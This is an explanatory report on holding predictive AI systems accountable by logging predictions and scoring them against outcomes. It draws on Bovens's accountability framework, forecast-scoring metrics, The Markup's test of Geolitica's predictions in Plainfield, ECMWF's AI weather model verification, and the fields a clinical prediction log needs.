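# Checking AI predictions against what happened: logs, audit trails and their limits as tools of accountability

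## What does it mean to check an AI system's predictions against outcomes?

Checking an AI system's predictions against outcomes means storing each prediction when the system makes it, finding out later what happened, and comparing the two. In principle, this shows how good the predictions are. Many AI systems in daily use make predictions about particular cases. Hospital software estimates the chance that a patient will fall seriously ill, a bank's model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and police software marks places where crime is likely.

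A prediction log stores each prediction with its time, the version of the system and the case it concerned. The outcome is what happened in that case, as measured by a stated rule from a stated source. The rule needs to be stated because a hospital could count a patient as ill based on a doctor's diagnosis, a blood test or a billing code, and these sometimes conflict. A log usually involves two organisations: the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on real cases. A software company and a hospital are a typical pair, but a bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer.

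Weather services began comparing their forecasts with the weather in the nineteenth century, and some of the scoring methods below come from them. With AI systems, outsiders can also use the comparison to challenge the organisations that build and run the systems, as journalists did when they compared crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes.

### Publishing, recording and answering

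Transparency, audit trails and accountability are different things, though people who write about AI oversight often confuse them. They are easy to confuse because each involves information about a system. A company can publish a great deal and keep careful records even when nobody can make it answer for anything.

A system is transparent to the extent that people outside the team that runs it can get information about it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports an index that scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their main models, from training data to economic impact. The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. How people use the models and how that use affects society, the topics closest to outcomes, were among those the industry as a whole disclosed least about. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023),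 part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of predictions, changes, approvals and actions from which a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. Under NIST's glossary entry *audit trail*, the record must be sufficient to re-create and examine the events that led to a given result. A prediction log can be part of an audit trail, but it does not record who changed the system, when, or with whose permission.

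*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example of what goes wrong without an audit trail. A chatbot on a bank's website answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for that customer's income. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running that day, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations, according to the paper, those facts are scattered across configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and email threads. A model card, the standard description that a developer publishes with a model, would not help much, because it describes the model at release and the problem arose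 months later. The paper also calls for the trail to be tamper-evident, so that a reviewer can detect later changes or deletions.

An audit trail doesn't have to be public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a principle of auditability for AI agents that carry out long chains of actions on their own, under which authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. A bank could meet that standard by giving its regulator access to the trail without showing it to customers.

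Most writing on AI takes its idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow meaning that lets a researcher establish whether accountability exists in a given case. Under this definition, an actor, such as an official or an agency, must report and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

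Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, though they need not be imposed, because otherwise an actor is merely handing over information. Consequences can include a fine, a forced resignation or ruinous publicity. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still hold an actor accountable if a parliament is ready to act on the findings. Openness alone is not enough for Bovens, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

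*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to algorithmic systems and divides the useful records into two kinds. Records from a system, such as a prediction log, show how it actually ran. Records about a system cover how people commissioned, built, tested and approved it. A forum will often need both. Suppose a hospital's log shows that the share of flagged patients who went on to fall ill dropped by half after a software update in March. The log gives the hospital's board a reason to ask what happened, and the board will probably find the answer in the record of the update.

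So a log belongs mainly to the informing stage of Bovens's scheme. It helps the forum ask better questions, but it does not create the forum or the consequences. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, similarly argues that audit findings have no effect until a forum works to understand and apply them. Several forums with different powers may also be involved. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight for AI in clinics, so a single missed diagnosis could concern a court, a doctors' professional body, the hospital's management and a regulator. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public, here the patient, as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, one that often has to make its claims through the courts.

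The organisation that must explain a decision may also lack the evidence to do so. A lender that refuses a loan because of an AI-assisted credit score may have to explain the refusal, while the company that supplied the score holds the technical records. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, find this mismatch common under European Union law.

### Taking account of context

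People also want a system to take account of the circumstances of each case. Computer scientists have used the term "context-aware" since 1994, at first for software that adapted to its location and to the people and objects nearby. Dey (2001), in *Understanding and Using Context*, found such definitions too specific, because the circumstances that matter change from one situation to the next. Dey's example is an electronic guide for visitors to an indoor attraction. Whether a visitor has come with other people is part of the context because it may affect which sights will interest them, but the weather is not, because the tour is indoors.

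A predictive system is context-aware if its output changes when a relevant circumstance of the case changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. A tour guide that ignored the visitor's companions would fail this test, as would one that rearranged the tour because of rain. This report later considers whether a record of correct predictions is evidence of this ability.

### Scoring the predictions

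Once a deployer has a log and the outcomes, somebody has to use them to judge how well the system predicted. Suppose a hospital runs a system on 1,000 patients, and 30 later fall ill. The base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs among all cases, is 3%. The system flags 100 patients as high risk, and 20 of those fall ill.

| | Fell ill | Stayed well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 80 | 100 |
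| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the system flagged, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that PPV is closer to what a clinician needs, because it starts from the prediction. Sensitivity starts from the outcome, which nobody knows yet when the flag appears.

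Plain accuracy is the share of all cases that the system got right. Here it is 20 plus 890 out of 1,000, or 91%. A system that never flags anyone would score higher, at 97%, because it would be right about all 970 patients who stay well.

Overall accuracy can be misleading when the predicted event is rare. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published results for 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) puts their overall accuracy at 96.6%. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert had replied that a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Finley's tornado predictions were still much better than chance. He was right 28 times out of 100, while Gilbert calculated that 100 tornado warnings scattered at random would have been right about twice. Gilbert proposed a new score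 that subtracted the hits expected by chance.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital. If the staff picked 100 patients at random, they could expect to find three who would fall ill, for a PPV of 3% and a sensitivity of 10%. The system does nearly seven times better on both measures, even though its PPV is only 20%, meaning four in five of its flags are false alarms.

Most systems produce a probability or a risk score, and the deployer chooses the threshold for flagging a case. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank cases, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome was scored above a random case without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose the hospital's system gives every flagged patient one score and everyone else a lower one. Pairing each of the 30 ill patients with each of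 the 970 well ones gives 29,100 pairs. The ill patient has the higher score in 17,800 pairs and the well patient in 800. The remaining 10,500 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.79.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the system gives each flagged patient a 20% chance of illness and each of the others about 1.1%, it is well calibrated, since 20 of the 100 and 10 of the 900 do fall ill. If it gave the flagged patients 60% instead, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but the stated risk for those patients would be three times too high. Real systems can also have a high AUROC and be miscalibrated. On data from 894 women, Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian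 tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

A well-calibrated system can still be unhelpful for making decisions. A system that gave all 1,000 patients a 3% chance would be perfectly calibrated if 30 of them turned out to have the condition, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whom to examine.

The Brier score responds to both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Its inventor worked for the US Weather Bureau and had a practical worry: forecasters were shading their forecasts to suit whatever scoring rule their employer used. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating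 an honest probability. His illustration was a set of ten rain forecasts. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who gave a 30% chance of rain every time, 30% being how often it rained. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice what the modern formula gives.)

With the well-calibrated probabilities, the hospital's system has a Brier score of 0.026, much better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. Most of that difference comes from the rarity of the illness. Giving every patient the 3% base rate scores 0.029, and the system improves on that by only about 11%. The version that gives flagged patients 60% scores 0.042, which is worse than giving everyone the base rate, although it flags the same people.

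A score therefore means little without a baseline, and the most important baseline for a deployer is what the staff would do without the system. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which compares acting on the flags with treating nobody and with treating everybody. The hospital must first decide how many false alarms it would accept for each ill patient found. If it would accept nine, the 80 false alarms cancel out about 9 of the 20 patients found, leaving a net gain of 11 per 1,000. Treating nobody gives a net gain of zero, and treating everybody gives a net loss of 78. If the hospital would accept only two false alarms per patient found, the same 100 flags produce a net loss of 20, and it would do better to switch the system off.

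## What has checking predictions against outcomes revealed?

A hospital can check predictions against its own patients' outcomes and keep the result private. Outsiders can rarely check a system in real use, because they need both the predictions and the outcomes and usually have neither. One exception involves Geolitica, an American company called PredPol until 2021, which sold crime prediction software to police departments. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, an October 2023 investigation by the US technology news outlet The Markup, compared ten months of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that police recorded there. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate of under half a percent.

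Geolitica has since closed, but the case is still worth examining closely because the headline figure, though correct, is a poor measure of how well the software placed its predictions.

### The Plainfield test

Geolitica's software used only the time, place and type of past incidents from a police department's crime reports. For Plainfield, it marked about 80 boxes, each roughly 500 feet on a side, on a map of the city every day. It assigned each box a type of crime and one of four overlapping police shifts, each a little over 11 hours long. The company advised officers to spend their free time in the boxes.

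The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) recounts how reporters followed a link on the Los Angeles Police Department's public website to an unprotected cloud server that held a log of predictions for dozens of departments. Neither Geolitica nor the police had given them the log, and outsiders could read it only because somebody had left the server open. The reporters downloaded 7.4 million predictions in January 2021. After dropping test runs and departments with less than six months of data, they had 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies. Geolitica called the data incomplete and partly erroneous, but accepted that the reports "appeared to be generated by PredPol".

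With the predictions alone, the reporters could show that the boxes fell disproportionately in poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. They could not yet show whether the predictions were right. Geolitica claimed that a police visit to a box deters crime there. If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, either the prediction was wrong or the visit worked, and crime reports cannot separate the two. The reporters therefore needed a record of which boxes officers had visited, so that they could set those boxes aside. (For the same reason, a good log includes the action that people took as well as the prediction.)

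The reporters asked all 38 departments for patrol data. Most replied that they had none or that it was not public. The best available test of the software came from Plainfield, the only department to supply more than a day or two of data. Officers there had visited just 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes, so few that the reporters at first assumed some records were missing. Late in their work, they learned from Plainfield officials that the department had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, and that any visit to a box was a coincidence.

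The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how the reporters linked the predictions to outcomes. They obtained crime reports through a public records request and used those from 25 February to 18 December 2018. They excluded later reports because the number fell sharply soon after that period for no clear reason. Of the 3,066 reports they used, 336 were for crimes the software was meant to predict: robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, vehicle theft and gun crime.

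The reporters counted a prediction as correct if somebody reported a crime of the predicted type, inside the box, during the predicted shift. They enlarged each box to 600 feet on a side, because Geolitica's map markers were often off-centre and the addresses in police reports could be vague. They also located hundreds of addresses by hand, after finding that an online mapping service sometimes placed them hundreds or thousands of feet off. Wherever they had to choose, they tried to favour the software.

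The table shows the results for the two categories that made up two-thirds of the predictions. Its last row is a rough estimate of what random guessing would have achieved.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.6% | 0.1% |
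| Crimes that random boxes would have matched | about 3 | about 4 |

The boxes and shifts overlapped, so one crime could match more than one prediction. The 20 robberies and assaults matched a total of 32 predictions. Across all crime types, the software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, a sensitivity of 10%, and its PPV was under 0.5%. Putting the 129 visited boxes back into the analysis made no significant difference.

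### How bad is half a percent?

The software could not have scored much higher, even if it had placed its boxes perfectly. It made 80 predictions a day, but Plainfield had little more than one crime a day of the types it predicted. Even counting every type of crime, including drinking in public, the busiest day had 22 reports. If each crime could confirm only one prediction, perfect software would have been right 1.4% of the time. Overlaps raise that maximum somewhat, but the success rate still reflects the number of boxes at least as much as their placement.

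Even so, a department that followed the software's advice would have sent officers to about 180 boxes flagged for robbery and assault for each one in which such a crime occurred, with each prediction covering a window of nearly half a day. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Markup that the long windows defeated the purpose, which was to have officers in the right place at the right time. Wrong predictions can also do more harm than wasting officers' time. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders, warned that "if you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

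The simplest way to judge where the software placed its boxes is to compare them with the same number of boxes placed at random. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for some 465 boxes measuring 600 feet on each side. On an average day the software issued 19 boxes for robbery and assault, and about nine of them were in force at any moment, covering 2% of the city. Random boxes would therefore have correctly predicted about 2% of the 139 robberies and assaults, or three. The software correctly predicted 20. For burglary, random boxes would have correctly predicted about four and the software correctly predicted eight, a difference small enough that luck could explain much of it.

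The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". On these figures, that is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault, where the software did roughly seven times better than chance. As with John Finley's tornado forecasts, the skill is visible only when the results are compared with chance.

Beating chance is easy, though, because crime clusters. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the city's blocks, according to research that The Markup cites. Somebody who marked those blocks would have done eleven times better than random. That figure is inflated because the blocks are chosen with hindsight, but it shows why a factor of seven is no great achievement. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had also used the software, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed their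 own experience led them to similar predictions.

Plainfield therefore lacked a comparison with a plain map of past crime. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that such a map is hard to improve on. The Daily Dot, a US news site, reported that a French researcher had replicated a study linked to two PredPol board members and found that police would get the same results by going to known hot spots. In *Youtube interview with Manny San Pedro on Crime Analysis and Data Science*, the criminologist Wheeler describes a test in Dallas of a different commercial method, which estimates risk from features of the area such as bars and subway entrances. Simply assuming that crime would occur in the same places as before gave much better predictions. Wheeler advises police departments to test a product before buying it by giving the vendor one year of local data, asking for predictions of the next year, and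 scoring them in-house.

Two of PredPol's founders made a sensible comparison in an experiment with the Los Angeles police, sending officers to the software's hot spots on some days and to hot spots picked by crime analysts on others. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) reports that officers made more arrests in the software's hot spots. But arrests depend on what officers do when they get there, so they are a poor measure of whether the software found more crime.

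The Plainfield outcomes are incomplete because they include only reported crimes. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found in 2019 that only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. This gap is too small to explain the software's low success rate. If unreported robberies and assaults fell inside the boxes as often as reported ones, the rate would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%. Underreporting also hides errors, because the software made its predictions from the same kind of crime reports that journalists used to score it. White and better-off victims are less likely to report a crime, according to the Bureau. The crimes they don't report are missing from both the software's data and the outcomes, so they never count as misses.

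The police department causes a smaller distortion by recording only the most serious offence in an incident. If a burglar killed somebody, the report would list only the murder, and a correct burglary prediction would count as wrong.

The Plainfield data cover one quiet year in a city of 54,000 people, so they don't show how the software did elsewhere. The company had told Elgin, which has about twice Plainfield's population, that the software might not work especially well in places with little crime. Los Angeles received more than a thousand predictions a day, but nobody outside has been able to score them this way because the patrol data are missing. The Plainfield data also can't show whether police visits prevent crime. Officers happened to visit 44 robbery-and-assault boxes, and no matching crime followed in any of them, but at a success rate of 0.6% one would expect none in 44 boxes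 anyway.

Even with these faults, a complete log is far better evidence than what buyers usually see. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who praised the software for a prediction ten feet from where a restaurant was robbed. The story may well be true, but software that matches 20 robberies and assaults in ten months will produce plenty of such stories, and a buyer who hears only those won't learn about the thousands of boxes where nothing happened. The Markup published its data and code, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun the analysis.

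### What followed for the company and the police

The analysis could have caused very little of what followed. Geolitica did not respond to the findings. A week before they appeared, Wired had reported that the company would shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code that made the crime predictions, and that their accuracy had played no part in the deal.

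Plainfield had dropped the software too. Its police department's contract set the price at $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the department dropped the software because officers hardly used it, and that the money might have gone to a summer mentoring programme for children. He also mentioned concerns about accuracy. The department had reached that view without anyone checking the logged predictions against what happened.

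In Bovens's terms, the reporters supplied information about an actor that no longer had to answer to anyone. If the city council had seen the same figures in early 2019, it could have asked why the department was paying for 80 predictions a day that its officers ignored, and refused to renew the contract. There was no technical obstacle to producing the figures then, since Geolitica had the predictions, the police had the crime reports and patrol records, and the reporters' matching rule requires only places and times.

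### Weather forecasts that anyone can check

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services, publishes regularly updated scores for the accuracy of its forecasts. Since 2025 these have included scores for an AI model.

ECMWF runs two forecasting systems side by side. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the laws of physics, while the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a machine-learning model that ECMWF trained on decades of past weather. A single-forecast version of AIFS went into service in February 2025. An ensemble version followed in July and produces 51 scenarios, so that users can see how likely each kind of weather is.

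*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) explains how ECMWF scores both. To check a forecast of the air temperature five days ahead, ECMWF compares it with the temperatures that weather stations measure on the day. For each station, it takes the forecast at the nearest point on the model's grid and corrects it by 0.65 degrees for every 100 metres of difference between the station's height and the model's terrain. It then squares the differences between forecast and measurement, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives the typical size of an error in degrees. For the ensemble, ECMWF uses a score that extends Brier's idea from a yes-or-no event such as rain to a range of possible temperatures.

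Checking forecasts for the upper atmosphere requires other data. Weather balloons measure some conditions there directly. ECMWF also scores forecasts against its "analysis", which combines observations with a short model forecast to reconstruct the whole atmosphere at a given moment.

ECMWF compares every score with a baseline. One baseline is a forecast that the weather will stay as it is now. Another is a set of forecasts from an older version of the physics model, which ECMWF keeps unchanged. If the old version also does better this year than last, the weather has probably been easier to predict, so less of the new model's improvement is due to the model itself. ECMWF can also compare its scores with those of other forecasting centres, because the centres exchange scores under standards agreed through the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency.

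By these measures the AI model is ahead. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors are typically 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for forecasts several days ahead. For rain the improvement is about 10%, which makes the AI forecast as good as a physics forecast issued half a day to a day later. The size of the lead depends on what is measured. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) gives a lead of 12 to 24 hours for forecasts this far ahead, while Haiden and colleagues found a lead of about 8 hours for large-scale patterns high in the atmosphere.

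More recent figures are similar. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, June 2026) reports that the AI ensemble's temperature errors at weather stations were up to 15% lower than the physics ensemble's. In winter, the AI ensemble also made 10 to 20% fewer large errors outside the tropics. The same presentation shows that the AI model does worse in some places, notably in mountainous terrain. It also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physics model but makes the storms too weak, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. People who depend on cyclone warnings need to know both facts, which an average over all weather would hide.

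Each year ECMWF also presents its scores to people who can act on them, a committee of representatives from the states it serves. In October 2025 the committee praised the AI model but noted the weak cyclones, a slight fall in the model's skill over the previous 12 months, and some surface forecasts on which other centres were ahead. This committee is much closer to Bovens's forum than anything Geolitica faced.

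The single-forecast AI model had good average scores and what ECMWF (2026) calls a very good start, but it then began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that staff named "rain pox". The AI model had not changed, but an upgrade to the physics model that supplies its starting conditions had altered the soil moisture figures. During training, the AI model had learned a physically false link between soil moisture and rain, and the new figures exposed it. ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained the model to rely less on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its scores.

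Before a later upgrade of the physics model, ECMWF tested the AI ensemble on the new starting conditions and found that its forecasts got worse. It therefore trained a new version of the ensemble and introduced it together with the physics upgrade on 12 May 2026. It also published scorecards for January to March 2026 that show how the new version performs with the old starting conditions and with the new ones.

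Experts still disagree about how to score forecasts. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* notes that smoother forecasts can get better error scores, because a model that predicts a sharp feature in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it forecast the feature and once where the feature occurred. Rare events are even harder to score. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested forecasts against two different reconstructions of the weather. With one of them, the AI models lost their advantage over the physics model in overall ensemble error at extreme temperatures, although they missed fewer heat records than the physics model with both. The organisers of the University of Reading's *Ver-AI workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts, Reading 2026* consider the in-depth assessment of AI forecasts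 "still very incomplete". But these experts can all see both the forecasts and the weather, which puts them in a much better position than the one the Plainfield reporters started from.

### Why scoring works so well for weather

Part of the reason is that the outcomes are known quickly. A five-day forecast can be scored after five days, and new forecasts arrive several times a day, so a model soon builds up a long record. Plainfield's predictions could also be checked quickly, since each shift was over within half a day. A bank, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and by then it may have replaced the model that made the prediction.

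Weather forecasters can also rely on measurements that the forecast doesn't affect, such as thermometer readings. In policing, the organisation that receives the predictions also writes the crime reports, and its officers find more to report in the places they patrol. Weather services have a mild version of this problem when they score forecasts against their own analysis, which their own model partly produces, so they also check against weather stations and balloons.

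Forecasting centres also agreed on scoring rules before the forecasts came in, and they all use the same ones. The Markup had to devise its rule nearly five years after the predictions, and a critic could fairly ask why it chose 600 feet rather than 1,000, or why a robbery ten minutes after the end of a shift should count as a miss. If Plainfield's contract had set a scoring rule and a minimum score, the department could have checked the software every month.

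Having another set of predictions to compare against matters just as much. The claim that the AI model has 5 to 15% less error is meaningful because the physics model forecasts the same weather for the same places. ECMWF gave up some useful comparisons in May 2026, when it stopped running four AI models from other developers, but it can still compare its forecasts with those of the physics model and the other centres. In Plainfield, only the software's predictions were available, so the reporters could count its failures but not say whether a crime analyst with a map would have had fewer.

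The last advantage, which no contract can provide, is that forecasting rain does not change the chance of rain. ECMWF can therefore score every forecast it issues, including those that people acted on. A crime prediction, however, is meant to change what happens. If Plainfield's officers had visited every box, as the company advised, the reporters would have had no unvisited boxes to score.

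## What must each entry in the log record?

Some gaps in a log cannot be filled later. In 2017 a hospital in the north-eastern United States began using TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. TREWS replaced a simpler alert that followed fixed rules. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) and were told that the new system was more reliable. The researchers could not check this against the old alert's results, because they had no records of them.

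More often, a log exists but leaves out something a reviewer later needs, as the police departments' records left out patrols. The table shows an invented entry for a hospital system that estimates each patient's chance of falling seriously ill.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Hospital stay 40817 |
| Time of prediction | 3 March, 14:05 |
| Version and settings | Model 2.3, settings of 1 March |
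| Inputs at that time | Age 71; heart rate 112 and breathing rate 24, both measured at 13:50; blood lactate missing |
| Score and threshold | 0.23; alert at 0.15 or above |
| Who saw it | Nurse N12 opened the alert at 14:31 |
| What they did | Nurse N12 called doctor D07 at 14:35 |
| Override and reason | Doctor D07 dismissed the alert at 14:50: "fast pulse expected after surgery" |
| Outcome | Moved to intensive care on 4 March, 09:20 |
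| Definition and source of outcome | Intensive care or death within 48 hours of the prediction, from the bed-management system |
| Status of outcome | Known; checked on 6 March |

The system's prediction for this patient was correct, and a doctor overruled it. A reader needs most of the rows to establish even these two facts, and removing the rows one at a time shows what each is for.

### The prediction

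Without the case identifier, nobody could connect the alert on 3 March with the move to intensive care the next morning. The identifier also prevents double counting. A system that scores every patient hourly may flag the same deteriorating patient a dozen times, and without identifiers those alerts would look like a dozen successes. A stay number is enough for both purposes, so the hospital can keep patients' names in a separate list with tighter access.

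Each entry must record the time of the prediction as well as the date, because the 48 hours for the outcome run from that time. If this patient had moved to intensive care at noon on 5 March, a prediction made at 14:05 on 3 March would count as right, but one made at 09:00 that day would count as wrong. The time also helps show whether the alert was useful, since even a correct alert comes too late to help if it reaches the ward after the doctor has phoned intensive care.

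The version field lets a reviewer separate one system's results from its successor's, but it needs to record more than the model's version number. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists other things that can change the output, including the code that prepares the data, the thresholds, the connections to other computers and the software the model relies on. If the laboratory's computer starts sending a test result in different units, the same model will produce different scores. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a compliance checklist for AI used in hiring, which includes checking whether the log records each call to another company's model and which version responded.

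The inputs take up the most space, but a hospital that doesn't log them often can't recover them later from its patient records. Ötles, Oh and colleagues tested this at the University of Michigan's hospital in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021). For nearly a year they ran a model that predicts infection with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, without showing the scores to staff. They then recalculated the scores for the same patients from the hospital's research database, which receives the information between a day and a week later. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live data and the database, and 20% differed more than 1% of the time. One possible reason is that staff backdate measurements, so the database can show a noon reading that staff entered later.

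The model's AUROC was 0.783 with the later data and 0.767 for the predictions it had made live. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. But a hospital that reconstructs its inputs is scoring predictions its system never made, and tidier data will tend to make the system look more accurate than it was.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made live inputs differ from reconstructed ones. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child welfare hotline have used a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 to help them decide which families to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers could calculate what the score should have been but could not reproduce the fault, so they could study its effects only because the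 county had stored the scores staff actually saw.

A log should also mark a missing input as missing, because a zero for previous reports about a family should mean that there were none, not that the query failed. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. In all four, the stated probabilities tended to be less reliable in periods when more inputs were missing. A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the system runs, so this field can give a warning before any outcomes are known.

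Storing the inputs creates a second copy of part of each patient's medical record, which the hospital must protect. Under the hiring checklist, organisations choose between logging the full content and logging only metadata, such as the time and the model version. Metadata takes up little space and reveals little. But with metadata alone, if a rejected applicant complains, nobody can compare the score with the CV that produced it.

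*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI in clinics, offers a compromise in which the log stores pointers to the patient's records and a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change. A reviewer can follow the pointers and recompute the hash to check whether the records have changed since the system used them. If somebody has corrected a heart rate, the reviewer can tell only that something changed, so pointers work well only when the hospital also keeps old versions of its records.

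*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard format for logging automated decisions and recommends storing personal inputs as hashes. Hashing alone doesn't hide a heart rate, because there are only a couple of hundred plausible values and anyone who knows the method can hash them all and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by mixing in a secret value before hashing. As long as the secret is safe, the hospital's own reviewers can confirm a value that somebody gives them, but they can't read the original value from the log. For a disputed case, they will usually want the actual values, under restricted access.

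If the log recorded only the word "alert" and not the score, the hospital could still count false alarms. But it could not calculate the AUROC, check calibration or work out the effect of a different threshold, because these all depend on the scores. For example, the stored score of 0.23 shows that raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 to reduce false alarms would have removed this patient's alert. The log also needs the threshold, because a score of 0.23 with no alert is a fault if the threshold is 0.15 but normal if it is 0.25.

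The log should record both the raw score and what staff saw, if the two differ. The Allegheny tool estimated two probabilities for every child involved in a call, converted each to a whole number from 1 to 20, and showed staff only the highest. A reviewer with only that number would not know which child or which risk it referred to.

### What people saw and did

Each entry must record who, if anyone, opened the alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 2023. Without this record, a hospital might credit the model with recoveries among patients whose alerts nobody had read, or blame it for deaths that a prompt response could have prevented.

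TREWS shows that staff will respond to alerts if the system suits their work. Henry and colleagues cite a study of two years of data from five hospitals, in which clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours.

The log must also record what staff did. Otherwise, an alert followed by antibiotics and a recovery would look like a false alarm. The Plainfield test needed patrol records for the same reason.

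An override needs its own field because organisations often store only the final decision. Suppose a bank's system recommends a loan, a loan officer refuses it, and the log contains only "refused". A reviewer would think the system had refused the loan, and would miss the system's error if the recommendation was wrong. When a person overrules the system, Solozobov's format therefore requires the original output, the replacement, the time, the person's role or code, and the reason.

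People are most likely to leave out the reason for a decision, and the Allegheny case shows why it is worth recording. Among calls displayed with a score between 11 and 15, staff chose to investigate nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They were evidently catching many of the tool's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that staff were drawing on the phone call or on the county's records, but could not tell from the data which. A short note from each staff member could have settled this. The answer matters because, if they were relying mostly on the records, staff would have missed the errors if they had been able to see only the score.

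These fields also record how staff work. A hospital could use them to identify the nurse who is slowest to open alerts, and nurses who expect that may click on every alert without reading it. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become an excuse for watching workers. Replacing names with codes such as N12 helps if ward managers do not hold the list of names. A short menu of reasons, with room for a comment, takes a doctor less time to fill in than an empty box, and the hospital can count the answers.

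### The outcome

The entry records the definition and source of the outcome because the hospital may later change them, and its figures from before and after a change are not comparable. The entry also records when the event happened, which is used to judge whether the prediction was right, and when the hospital found out, which shows what a reviewer could have known on a given date.

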